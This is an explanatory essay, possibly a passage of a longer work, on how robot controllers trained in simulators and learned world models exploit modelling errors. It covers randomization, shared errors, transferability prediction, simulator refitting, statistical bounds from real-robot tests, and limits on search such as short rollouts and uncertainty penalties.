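Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to make noisy or how. They argue that his approach often takes many experiments and much fine-tuning, the work that automatic design is supposed to save. Their example is walking robots, where it is hard to say what sort of noise would represent a slipping foot.

Jakobi had conceded that identifying the unreliable details is the hardest part and that they can be "subtle and hard to spot". For example, a sensor model might return values in the right range but in a pattern that no real sensor produces.

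His procedure does make the task smaller than it sounds. A controller can only learn to rely on what is in the program, so the designer has to check only the program's contents, minus the few interactions chosen at the start, rather than everything in the world that the simulator gets wrong. With 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, one person can do that. Things that exist only in reality can still disturb the controller, but it can't have learned to depend on them.

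Jakobi also argued that a harder task need not take more work to simulate. A maze with a long series of junctions, each signalled by its own lamp, would be much harder for the controller but would need almost the same simulator. The work depends on how complicated the interactions chosen for the simulation are. He thought it too early to say whether future robots would depend on simple interactions.

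The list of details to randomize is far longer for a modern physics engine, and nobody can write one for a video model with billions of weights. Ensembles partly solve this problem because their networks differ wherever the data don't determine the prediction, so nobody has to choose what to vary. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, as Iannotta and colleagues describe it, draws the settings from a distribution that changes during training. This helps with how much to vary each setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to vary.

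### What wide variation costs

A policy that must work in every version of the simulator can't be ideal for all of them. Suppose the best force for pushing a box equals its friction, f, and the penalty for using a force a is (f − a)². If f is equally likely to lie anywhere within w of a middle value and the policy can't measure it, the best choice is the middle value, and the average penalty is w²/3. Doubling the range of friction quadruples the average penalty.

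Iannotta and colleagues measured this drawback on a robot arm that had to push a box so that it stopped within 3 centimetres of a target. In simulation they varied the box's mass from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, along with its friction against the table and against the tool. In a harder variant they also moved its centre of mass by up to 4 centimetres either way. The policy trained with ordinary domain randomization received the positions of the arm and the box and its own last action, but not the randomized values. For comparison, another policy received the true values, which is possible only in a simulator. A third kind estimated them from the box's recent movements, and the best of these learned to do so by predicting where the box would go next.

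| Policy | Simulator | Robot | Simulator, centre of mass varied | Robot, centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Best estimating policy | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Given the true values | 97% | – | 95% | – |

In the last row, a policy that knew the centre of mass still succeeded 95% of the time, so the unbalanced boxes were not much harder to push. The ordinary policy's success rate was 27 percentage points lower because it had to use one strategy for boxes that needed different ones.

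Estimating the values made up some of this difference, but not reliably. Another version, trained to output the true mass, friction and centre of mass, did only about as well on the unbalanced real boxes as ordinary randomization (33% against 32%). A third version did well in some training runs but failed to learn the task in one. The figures average only three training runs per method.

Variation also hides real and useful features. Jakobi acknowledged that a minimal simulation stops evolution from finding solutions the designer hadn't thought of, and he called Thompson's tone-detecting circuit a beautiful example of what evolution on real hardware can find. However, a controller that uses only the chosen features can't depend on the peculiarities of one laboratory. But if the designer leaves out a feature the task requires, nothing reliable will evolve.

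### Errors that every version shares

Randomization removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some versions. In the formula for the T-maze, an error that every version shares has p = 1, so exploiting it always helps. Habitat's navigation policies could have trained in thousands of buildings with random lighting and still learned to slide along walls, because the same rule would have let them slide in every building.

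The arithmetic of selection shows how much this matters. Let each version's error have a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two versions. The average over K versions then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first doesn't. In the earlier example of a search through 1,000 controllers, a single simulator with errors of 10 points picked a controller with a true score of about 23, while a perfect simulator would have picked one with a score of 32. Averaging over five simulators with independent errors raises the true score to about 30, and averaging over 100 raises it to almost 32. If the simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true score is 25.6 with five simulators and only 26.4 with 100.

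The contrast is sharper with the rare bug that added 100 false points. If only one of five versions contains the bug, a controller that exploits it gains 20 points on average, and the best controllers that don't exploit it will usually score higher. The same controller gains the full 100 points if all five versions contain the bug, and it wins whenever the search finds it.

Many real simulators share errors of this kind. Aljalbout and colleagues report that most simulators treat robots as perfectly rigid and motors as producing the requested force instantly. Randomizing the friction or mass doesn't make a simulated arm bend. In the pushing experiment, Iannotta and colleagues varied how long each action lasted but fixed the physics time step at 0.005 seconds to keep the calculation stable, so any numerical error from that step length would appear in every version.

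A simulator's random noise can also be wrong. Simulators usually give each sensor independent noise, but the noise in real sensors can be correlated. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart, with separate circuit boards and batteries, and recorded their readings for a minute. The fluctuations had a correlation of 85% with a lamp two feet away and 98% with only dim daylight. If a policy averages two such sensors, the noise falls by 29% in the simulator, but with a correlation of 85% it falls by only 4% on the robot. If the policy takes the difference between them, it gets a much cleaner signal on the robot than in the simulator. Varying the strength of independent noise between trials would not reveal either effect.

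Meeden then evolved Khepera controllers that had to keep facing a light, some with independent noise and some with partly shared noise. When she first moved them to the robot, both groups got much worse, and the difference between them was not significant. After further evolution on the robot, the group that began with shared noise scored 0.795 out of 1 and the other scored 0.763. With stronger noise, the two groups were nearly equal. The more realistic shared noise helped a little in this task, and Meeden knew to add it only because she had measured the sensors.

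Ensembles have the same weakness, because networks fitted to the same recordings all lack whatever the recordings lack. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, five video models may all show a missed grasp as a success, and their agreement would look like certainty. A safety proof that covers a whole set of models has the same limitation if none of those models includes the real system's behaviour.

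The pushing results suggest that shared errors also matter when nobody has noticed an exploit. The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 grams, well inside the range used in training, but the best policy's success rate fell from 99% to 78% on the robot, and from 78% to 48% with unbalanced boxes. At least part of the drop therefore probably came from details that the randomization missed or got wrong. The experiment can't show which ones, or whether the policy had learned to exploit them.

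Engineers can vary the simulator's structure as well as its settings, such as by training with several time steps, contact rules or physics engines. This makes it harder to exploit errors specific to one program, but not assumptions that all the programs share. Aljalbout and colleagues describe another approach, which is to train a network on the differences between simulated and real movements and use it to correct the simulator. Researchers have done this for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones and for joints that bend and stick. The correction can capture errors that nobody had identified, but it requires recordings from the real machine and is itself a learned model, with little data to support its predictions outside the recorded conditions.

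## Spending scarce real tests on checking

Tests on the real robot exposed Habitat's sliding rule, which varying the buildings would not have done. Such tests are slow and hard on the hardware, so a designer who can run only ten has to choose which behaviours to test.

### Testing the ten best candidates

The obvious plan is to test the controllers that score highest in the simulator. In the earlier example with ordinary errors, a search through 1,000 controllers returned one with a true score of about 23, while a perfect simulator would have found one with a true score of about 32. Suppose an engineer runs the ten highest-scoring controllers on the robot, measures their true scores exactly and keeps the best. The ten have an average true score of about 19, but they still differ from one another by about 7 points because the simulated score accounts for only half of the variation in true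 scores. The best of them has a true score of about 30 on average, so ten tests recover most of the 9 points lost to the simulator's errors.

The plan works much worse with the rare bug that gave one controller in 10,000 a false bonus of 100 points. A search through 100,000 candidates finds about ten buggy controllers, all ranked above every other candidate. Slightly more than half of such searches find ten or more, and the engineer then uses all ten tests on worthless controllers with the same fault. It would be better to test one, work out which other candidates resemble it, and use the remaining tests on different ones.

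### Predicting which gaits will transfer

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux based their transferability approach on roughly this idea. They assume that a simulator is accurate for some behaviours and use real tests to learn which ones. They then use evolution to search for controllers that score well in the simulator and whose behaviour it probably predicts correctly.

The four-legged robot whose gaits Mouret and colleagues charted with 5,500 real trials shows why this could work. Its controller swung eight motors back and forth and had two adjustable numbers, one for the size of the swing and one for its centre. The simulator's chart had four main peaks where the robot walked far, but the real robot's chart seemed to have only one. The high-scoring regions of the two charts overlapped in a small zone around a single peak. An optimizer that stayed in that zone would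 find gaits that worked both in simulation and on the real robot.

To find the zone without thousands of trials, one first needs a measure of how wrong the simulator is about a given gait. Mouret and colleagues recorded the path of the robot's centre in the simulator and on the real robot, then added up the squared distances between matching points:

D = Σ |simulated position at time t − real position at time t|²

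They compared whole paths rather than only the distance walked, which was the score. A simulator can get the distance right for the wrong reasons, and comparing whole paths makes such a match less likely to be mistaken for accuracy.

The program can calculate D only for gaits that it has tried on the robot, so it has to predict D for the rest. It describes each gait by three numbers from the simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the direction the robot faces at the end. For a new gait it takes a weighted average of the measured differences, in which similar gaits count for more. In a common form of this method,

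predicted D = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (distance between the new gait and tested gait i)²

Suppose the simulator was off by 50 for one tested gait and by 800 for another, and a new gait is twice as far from the second as from the first. The weights are then 1 and ¼, and the predicted difference is (50 + 200)/1.25 = 200.

Mouret and colleagues argue for predicting the simulator's error instead of the real distance, because a program that predicts how far a robot will walk from a handful of trials has to learn a new simulator from scratch, including the physics that the old one already contained. Learning where the old simulator fails is often easier. If gaits with very fast leg movements transfer badly, for example, one threshold on a frequency setting will catch them. Some simulators make robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, which can be detected from the height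 of the robot's centre alone.

Each run of the method evolved 40 controllers for 200 generations, or about 8,000 simulated trials. Every 20 generations, the program picked the controller that differed most from the others, tested it on the robot and updated the predictor, so a run used about ten real tests. Selection favored a long simulated distance and a small predicted difference, and the algorithm kept a range of compromises between these two goals. At the end, it returned the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted transfer passed a threshold the designer had set.

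The researchers spread the real tests over the course of the search, rather than doing them all before it began, because the population moves towards high-scoring gaits as it evolves. The predictor most needs to be accurate for those gaits.

### What ten tests achieved

Mouret and colleagues compared this method with several others and ran each at least ten times. One evolved gaits in the simulator alone, and they covered only about a third of the predicted distance on the robot. A second took such a gait and adjusted it on the robot in ten small steps. A third evolved gaits entirely on the robot, in 20 tests. Two others used real tests to predict the distance walked, without a simulator.

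The transferability approach produced the gaits that walked farthest on the real robot, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.006), and they covered nearly the same distance in the simulator. Adjusting the simulated winner on the robot helped significantly, but the resulting gaits were still much worse than those from the transferability approach. This may be because, as Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues warn in *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, further evolution on the robot may not correct behaviour that evolved to exploit a simulator's flaws. If a gait works well only in the simulator, small changes may never turn it into one that works well on the robot. Predicting the distance directly was better than using the simulator alone but not significantly better than evolving on the robot.

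The method found neither the best possible gaits in the simulator nor the best possible gaits on the robot, both of which covered about 1,500 millimetres. Mouret and colleagues expected this, since the best real gaits are probably finely tuned and hard to simulate. They describe the problem as simple, with only two numbers to adjust and many good solutions. They report similar results from a second experiment, inspired by Jakobi's T-maze, but two experiments of this size can't show how many tests a controller with thousands of adjustable numbers would need.

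Some simulated gaits transfer without any checking during the search. Valsalam and colleagues evolved a trotting gait for another four-legged robot with no hardware trials before or during evolution. They modeled the robot with simple blocks that matched its shape and weight, and added two kinds of noise to the motors: small fluctuations of about 2.5%, and larger drifts of about 20% that occurred a few times per trial. The gait worked when transferred to the real robot, including on different surfaces. This partly answers Mouret and colleagues' objection that nobody knows how to add noise for walking robots, although Valsalam and colleagues also restricted the search to controllers with a symmetrical structure.

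### Using the tests to repair the simulator

The transferability approach leaves the simulator's errors in place and steers the search away from them. A designer can instead use each real test to correct the simulator. In *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, Bongard and Lipson (2004) did this for robots with unforeseen damage. Their program evolves a simulator that accounts for the damage, then a controller that compensates for it.

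The program keeps a population of candidate simulators, each of which models the robot's body differently. After each trial on the robot, it evolves these simulators until they reproduce the results of every trial so far. It then searches for the action for which their predictions differ most, and the robot performs that action next. Once the simulators are good enough, the program evolves a controller in the best one.

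Suppose three simulators fit the recorded data equally well. One models a shortened left leg, another a battery that has slipped to the left, and the third a tilt sensor that reports late. If all three predict a tilt of 5 degrees when the robot crouches, a crouching trial can't distinguish them. If they predict tilts of 2, 10 and 25 degrees when the robot lifts its right legs, a single trial with a reasonably accurate sensor rules out at least two.

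Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, applied this kind of self-modelling to a physical four-legged robot. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) reports that this took only 15 real tests, but argues that finding the correct model of the body would usually take many more. In a simulated experiment, Bongard and Lipson needed between 600 and 1,500 tests to identify the model consistently. The same paper cites work by other groups that took about 240 real tests for a six-legged robot and about 400 for a robot arm. Higher figures favour the competing method that the paper presents, but the range suggests that 15 tests was an unusually good case.

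Repairing the simulator can make more behaviours available. If the simulator is wrong about a fast gait and a few tests correct it, evolution can use that gait, while the transferability approach would avoid it. But refitting can correct only what the simulator's adjustable settings can represent. Mouret and colleagues doubt that any algorithm would discover fluid dynamics by adjusting a simulator made for rigid bodies. If water resistance is slowing the robot, refitting may make the simulated legs heavier, which could reproduce the recorded trials but give wrong results at other speeds.

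Choosing tests by disagreement also has the weakness of ensembles, because it can miss an error that every candidate model shares. Running the behaviour that the optimizer currently ranks highest on the real robot can reveal such an error, because it compares the prediction with what the robot does.

### Refitting a video model as the policy changes

Learned models allow the same two uses of real tests, although refitting is more common because these models are made by training. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies inside a video model. Each policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. As training changes the policy, its behavior moves away from the video model's training data, and hallucinated successes become more likely.

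To correct this, Jiang and colleagues train a video model on runs by the starting policy, improve the policy inside it, record new runs by the improved policy and then refit the model. They refit it once, unlike older methods that update the model continually. They also start some rollouts shortly before the point where the task usually goes wrong, so that errors in the video model have fewer steps to build up.

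They measured the benefit of refitting in LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO stands in for the real world, and the policy trains against the video model. The figures below are averages over two groups of ten tasks.

| Runs used to train the video model | Policy's success rate in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No training in the video model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
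| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 runs added 1.7 points when they came from the starting policy and 6.7 when they came from the improved policy. Before the refit, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The two agreed better afterwards. This fits the quadruped experiment, where Mouret and colleagues put their tests where the search was heading. Starting rollouts near the difficult moment made a smaller difference. Without this step, the average fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

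Policies improved in the video model also did better on physical robots. Their average success rate on three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. Each task had 30 trials, so each average covers 90. The Franka gain is far too large to be chance, while the Piper gain, from 14 successes to 26, is about two standard errors. With a different starting policy, the Piper's success rate rose from 34.4% to 56.7%.

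The evidence for refitting comes only from a simulator, because Jiang and colleagues left it out of the physical robot experiments for efficiency. They instead varied the data in advance by recording runs from versions of the starting policy saved at different stages of its training. This took 360 runs on the Franka and 570 on the Piper, far more than the ten tests in the quadruped experiment. The physical robot results therefore support training in a carefully built video model, but they do not show that refitting works.

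### Asking which prediction looks real

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting a learned model without new runs by showing a person two short predictions and asking which is more physically plausible. This takes less skill than demonstrating a difficult task, since most people can see that a character shouldn't walk through a wall.

People judging the character's behavior have to be asked whether it is realistic. In the paper's example, a character reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while the proper route takes seven. Someone asked how well the character did the task might prefer the shortcut, and training on that preference would reinforce the error.

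Each comparison covers one step. If the model gives prediction A a probability of p(A) and prediction B a probability of p(B), the method takes the chance that a person prefers A to be

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to A, which is correct, and 0.6 to a step through the wall. The formula gives A a 25% chance of being preferred. When the label favours A, training adjusts the model to raise that chance. A label marks the better of two predictions but doesn't show what should have happened, so it carries little information. On small puzzles, Bhamidipaty and colleagues estimate that a model trained from scratch needs about a million labels to match what it can learn from 1,000 recorded steps. With a million labels, though, it did much better on one sliding puzzle.

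RENEW starts with a trained model and requests labels more often for steps where the model is uncertain, so each label is more useful. The model is an ensemble of three networks, and RENEW measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. In the maze experiments, each network first trained on 500 recorded steps, and RENEW then used 1,600 labels. The table gives the share of steps the model predicted correctly.

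| Maze | Before labelling | Labels from random situations | Labels from uncertain situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Labelling uncertain situations helped at every maze size, though the confidence intervals for targeted and random labelling overlap in the two larger mazes. Targeted labelling also avoided some damage to what the model had already learned. In *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, it improved the original model, while random labelling made it worse.

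A program with access to each game's true rules produced all of these labels. It chose whichever prediction was closer to what would really happen, and it made no mistakes. Human labels would contain errors. They would also cover fewer kinds of fault, because people notice a vanishing object more easily than a gripper a few millimetres out of place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say they aim only at obvious violations.

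The experiment also measured prediction accuracy, not how well a policy trained in the repaired model would do in the real maze, and the two can differ a great deal. At 94.9% accuracy, a 20-step route would contain at least one wrong prediction about 65% of the time if errors were independent and evenly spread. An optimizer could also exploit errors concentrated in a few places, since one remaining gap in a wall could be enough for a shortcut.

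### How much a clean record proves

Real tests can also show whether a finished policy is reliable enough to use, and for this purpose it is possible to say exactly how much a given number of tests is worth. Suppose a policy fails in a share p of all trials. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

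p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 30 tests the exact bound is 9.5%, so a policy with a perfect record could still fail almost one time in ten. With 10 tests the bound is 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. A policy with a failure rate above the bound would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. This does not give the policy a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the tests.

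Jakobi's maze robot turned the correct way in all 60 of its trials, which rules out failure rates above about 5%. His camera robot failed five times in 200 trials, and a similar calculation gives about the same limit, so its record is about as strong a guarantee as the maze robot's despite the failures.

The number of tests needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a designer needs about three million tests without a failure. At ten seconds each, which is how long Mouret and colleagues let their robot walk, that is nearly a year of continuous walking.

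All this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the result depends on the surface, thirty trials on one floor in one afternoon may provide little more evidence than one trial. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit could have passed any number of tests on the chip it evolved on and still failed on another.

### Tests that have guided the search

The bound also assumes that nobody chose the policy for its results in the same tests. Suppose a search produces 20 policies that all fail 10% of the time, and an engineer gives each one 30 trials. Each policy has a 4% chance of passing all 30, but the chance that at least one of them does is 58%. If the engineer picks that policy and reports its 30 successes, the record seems to rule out its true failure rate. With 100 such policies, at least one is almost certain to pass every trial.

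This is the optimizer's curse with real tests in place of a simulator. One remedy is to require more clean tests of each policy as the number of policies tried grows. To keep the overall risk of error at 5% with ten policies, the risk for each must be 0.5%, which takes about 50 clean tests to exclude a failure rate of 10%, instead of about 30. A simpler remedy is to use only some of the tests for the search, fix the policy, and then run 30 new trials on it. If all 30 are clean, they bound the failure rate at about 10%, however many candidates the search tried.

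The guarantee weakens again if the policy fails one of the held-back tests and the engineer goes back to improve it. The new policy needs new tests, because the engineer used the old ones to develop it. If this happens repeatedly, passing even new tests is weaker evidence. If ten successive policies each fail a little more than 10% of the time and each faces 30 new tests, the chance that at least one passes all 30 is roughly a third.

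The search can also fit the policy to the test conditions if they are reused. Ofria's self-copying programs adapted to his fixed test inputs in this way, and more tests with the same inputs would not have helped.

In the transferability approach, the ten real tests guide the search and usually involve ten different gaits, so they can't show how reliable the final gait is. Mouret and colleagues ran the chosen gaits on the robot afterwards, and those runs show that the method worked. But they measured the average distance across many runs of the method, not how often a given gait fails.

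Choosing a baseline by its test results can also make a new method look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues tested several saved starting policies in the real world and reported the performance of the best one as their baseline. If the reported trials were the ones used to choose the policy, the baseline is probably a little too high, and training in the video model probably improved performance a little more than it appears.

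### Exploiting the predictor of transfer

A predictor of transfer is also a model, so an optimizer that searches for high predicted transfer will tend to find gaits for which the prediction is too optimistic. The predictor that Mouret and colleagues used takes a weighted average of measured errors, so it never predicts an error larger than the largest it has measured. For a gait unlike anything tested, it predicts roughly the average error of all the tests. If the first few tested gaits all transfer well, it will predict good transfer for every gait.

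The predictor also uses only three numbers from the simulated run. Two gaits with the same distance, height and final direction get the same prediction, even if one of them slips at every step on the real robot. Where such gaits exist, selection for simulated distance will favour the ones whose real slipping the simulator doesn't penalize, and the predictor won't prevent this.

The rare-bug example shows roughly how much an imperfect predictor helps. Suppose the predictor recognizes 95% of buggy controllers and misses the rest at random. A search through 100,000 candidates includes about ten buggy ones, and the chance that the predictor misses at least one is about 39%. Without the predictor, the search would almost certainly select a buggy controller. But a search through a million candidates includes about 100 buggy ones, and the predictor will almost certainly miss at least one, which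 the search will then select. The predictor therefore lets the designer search about 20 times as many candidates for the same risk of selecting a buggy controller.

Further tests during the search can correct the predictor if they include the gaits that exploit its errors. Always testing the controller that differs most from the others spreads the tests out, but it may miss a fault shared by most of the population. A designer could alternate between testing unusual candidates and testing the current favourite. In the quadruped experiment, the chosen gaits performed almost equally well in the simulator and on the robot, so there was no sign of trouble. However, evolution had only two numbers to adjust, which left little room to find a gait that would exploit the predictor's errors.

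### Failures that nobody can afford to repeat

These methods depend on observing failures. When a walking robot falls, someone sees it within seconds, picks the robot up and records the result. The transferability approach needs such failures because a predictor trained only on successful transfers cannot learn where transfer fails.

The 3/n rule gives the number of tests needed to check for rare failures. Engineers can sometimes do better than random trials by testing in conditions where failure is likely, such as on wet floors or with low batteries. This helps if they know what those conditions are. If nobody has thought of an error, they still have to wait for it to occur in random trials, which it rarely will.

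When failures are delayed, the length of each test matters as well as the number of tests. Thirty ten-second trials can't reveal that a gait loosens a joint over several months. Testing more copies of the robot doesn't shorten the wait, though running them under heavier loads may. Speeding up wear this way relies on a theory of how wear depends on load, so part of the evidence again comes from a model.

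Irreversible harm is a different problem because the test that would reveal it may also cause it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and drove on, dragging the person. Engineers can add that case to a model's data now, but to collect it deliberately beforehand, they would have had to think of the situation and use a dummy instead of a real pedestrian.

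Engineers sensibly use dummies, low speeds and safety tethers to learn about dangerous behaviour at acceptable risk, but each makes the test differ from real use. A robot that walks safely on a tether may depend on the tether's slight support, and a search that selects gaits using tethered trials can favour gaits that need it. These harmless substitutes are therefore models of the harmful situation, and engineers have to judge how far to trust them without seeing the real failure.

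RENEW avoids the physical danger because a person can judge an imagined accident without anyone causing it. That might make it useful for obvious physical mistakes in situations too dangerous to test. But the judgment comes from the person's understanding of what would happen rather than from a real test, so it is least reliable for harms that people don't recognize or expect.

A designer could also treat every behaviour far from the tested ones as unsafe. This would stop the predictor from approving unfamiliar gaits by default, but it would also reject many that would have worked. Familiar behaviours could still have failures that develop slowly or depend on rare conditions. Monitoring after deployment may catch some of these in time to limit the damage, but it can't prevent immediate, irreversible harm if it detects the problem only when the first failure occurs.

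## Limiting how hard and how far the optimizer searches

An optimizer can't exploit an error it never reaches, so a designer can restrict the search by offering fewer policies, keeping rollouts short or penalising predictions that look unreliable. These limits don't require testing every policy in the real world, which helps when failures are harmful or expensive. But someone has to decide how strict the limits should be, and strict limits can exclude good behaviour along with bad.

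### Robot swarms built from ready-made parts

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested how well different design methods cross the reality gap. They used a swarm of 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 70 millimetres across, in a walled arena of just under 5 square metres. All 20 ran the same program. The swarm had five missions: gathering on either of two black patches, gathering on a single patch, making round trips between food and a nest, sheltering in a three-sided enclosure, and passing through a gate in one direction. Each mission had a numerical score, such as the number of round trips in three minutes.

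Nine of the methods evolved neural networks that turned 25 inputs, mostly sensor readings, into two wheel speeds. The simplest method, EvoStick, kept the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and replaced the rest with mutated copies. The more advanced methods included CMA-ES, the algorithm that Ha and Schmidhuber used in their imagined *Doom* game.

A tenth method, Chocolate, built programs from parts that people had written in advance for no particular mission. The parts were six behaviours, such as exploring, stopping and moving towards a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or the number of robots nearby. Chocolate searched for a good combination of parts and tuned their settings. For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed program called RandomWalk, which drove each robot straight until it met an obstacle and then turned it for a random time.

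Each design method produced ten programs per mission and had 200,000 simulation runs for each program. On real robots, that many runs would take at least nine months. All the methods used the same simulator, with noise and random starting conditions.

In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate's programs, sometimes better, and all of them clearly beat RandomWalk. On the robots, Chocolate's scores fell somewhat, but the networks' fell much more. The networks did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk, whose score hardly changed. The small differences between the nine network methods in simulation disappeared on the robots.

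Part of the drop probably came from friction. Simulated robots slipped along the walls and past one another, while real ones tended to get stuck, a mismatch similar to the sliding error in Habitat. The real robots also differed slightly from each other, so the orderly circular movements that some networks produced in simulation became irregular.

### Why fewer options might help

Hasselmann and colleagues explain their result by analogy with overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the quirks of its training data and then predicts new data badly. A neural network can represent far more ways of reacting to its sensors than Chocolate can, including many that work only in the simulator. Chocolate's search is therefore less likely to find one that depends on the simulator's errors.

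RandomWalk's steady score supports this explanation. The simulator predicted well for a program that no optimizer had chosen, but badly for programs that scored highly in it. However, a simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to predict a random walk's score, so this result doesn't show that it was accurate for every sensible behaviour.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of their quality. Chocolate's parts reflect human knowledge about what robots can usefully do, and a small set of badly chosen parts might transfer no better than a network. Comparing networks of different sizes provides a rough check. The smallest fixed networks, with 50 adjustable weights, did not do noticeably better on the robots than the larger ones, with about 350. Reducing the number of weights may therefore not help unless it removes the reactions that exploit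 the simulator. A press release from IRIDIA, the researchers' laboratory in Brussels, calls it a "working hypothesis" that coarser building blocks reduce overfitting.

Removing policies from a search cannot create a reversed pair, in which the model ranks the worse of two policies higher. But reversed pairs may remain even when only a few policies are left, so the case for Chocolate depends on its results.

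Every method had the same number of simulation runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shorter search would have transferred better. The nearest evidence is that the advanced evolutionary methods did no better than EvoStick, either in simulation or on the robots. Machine learning engineers often use early stopping, which means ending training when results on held-back data get worse. Based on some earlier results, Hasselmann and colleagues think early stopping could help with robot swarms, but they say a reliable method needs more research.

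The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In the rare-bug example, real performance peaked at about 1,000 candidates, but the simulated score kept rising. A designer would need real trials, or a second simulator with different errors, to notice the peak.

### Short rollouts from real states

With a learned model, a designer can limit how far ahead the optimizer looks. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts from a state the real system has visited, runs the current policy inside the model for a few steps, and then starts again from another real state. Errors can build up over only those few steps, even if the task itself lasts 1,000 steps.

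Short rollouts have a cost, because their starting points come from earlier policies. If the current policy would lead the robot somewhere else, the training data describe the wrong places. The researchers derived a limit on how much the method can overestimate a policy's real return. For rewards of at most 1, it simplifies to

2h × (h × γᵏ × d + k × m)

Here k is the number of steps in each rollout and h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The quantity d measures how much the current policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and m is the model's error per step, averaged over the states the current policy visits.

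Adding a step to rollouts of k steps lowers the first term in the brackets by γᵏd and raises the second by m. The extra step therefore improves the limit as long as γᵏd is greater than m. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.10 and m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. With a more accurate model (m = 0.05), it is 69 steps. If m is 0.10 or more, no rollout length improves the limit, so the formula gives no reason to use the model.

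The limit is useful for showing this trade-off but not for predicting performance. In the 11-step case it allows an overestimate of nearly 2,000 points, although the highest possible return is 100. An earlier version was even more pessimistic. It assumed that the model's error could grow by 2d as the policy changed, and its optimal number of steps was always zero. Janner and colleagues then measured the actual growth in error by training models on data from one policy and testing them on later versions of that policy. The error increased as the policy changed, but more slowly for models with more training data, which justified some use of the model.

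The tests of MBPO used standard control tasks, with a physics simulator standing in for the real world. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 as training went on. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but gave worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

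The researchers also looked for exploitation directly. For a trained hopping policy, returns in the model and in the physics simulator were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the policies' returns. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough. But MBPO also used an ensemble and kept collecting new data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of short rollouts.

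*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents the method as a practical remedy. It reports that training often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one, with the real steps as a safeguard against the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to where the model seems reliable, instead of treating every starting state alike.

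The safe horizon calculated by Bhamidipaty and colleagues limits how far ahead rewards count. MBPO uses short rollouts but still optimizes reward over the whole run, so it trains a separate network to estimate the total reward that follows from each state and action. If an action causes damage 500 steps later, a 15-step rollout won't show it, and the optimizer depends on that network's estimate. The method still needs long-range prediction, but moves some of it from the model to the network, which can also be wrong.

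### Subtracting the uncertainty

Real states are a safeguard only while the data cover the behaviour that the optimizer wants to use. In offline reinforcement learning, the optimizer has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect any more, so nothing will correct a model that overrates an unfamiliar action. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to this setting by charging the policy for uncertainty. At each step they replaced the predicted reward r with

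r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error at that step and λ sets the price of uncertainty.

Suppose a robot has two plans. A familiar route has a predicted return of 60 and a total uncertainty of 2. An unfamiliar shortcut has a predicted return of 90 and a total uncertainty of 12.

| λ | Score of the familiar route | Score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 58 | 78 |
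| 3 | 54 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 |

The choice switches at λ = (90 − 60)/(12 − 2) = 3. The optimizer takes the shortcut below that value and the familiar route above it. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on the shortcut's real return, which we can't learn from this calculation. Switching avoids a bad mistake if that return is 20, but gives up a better plan if it is 85.

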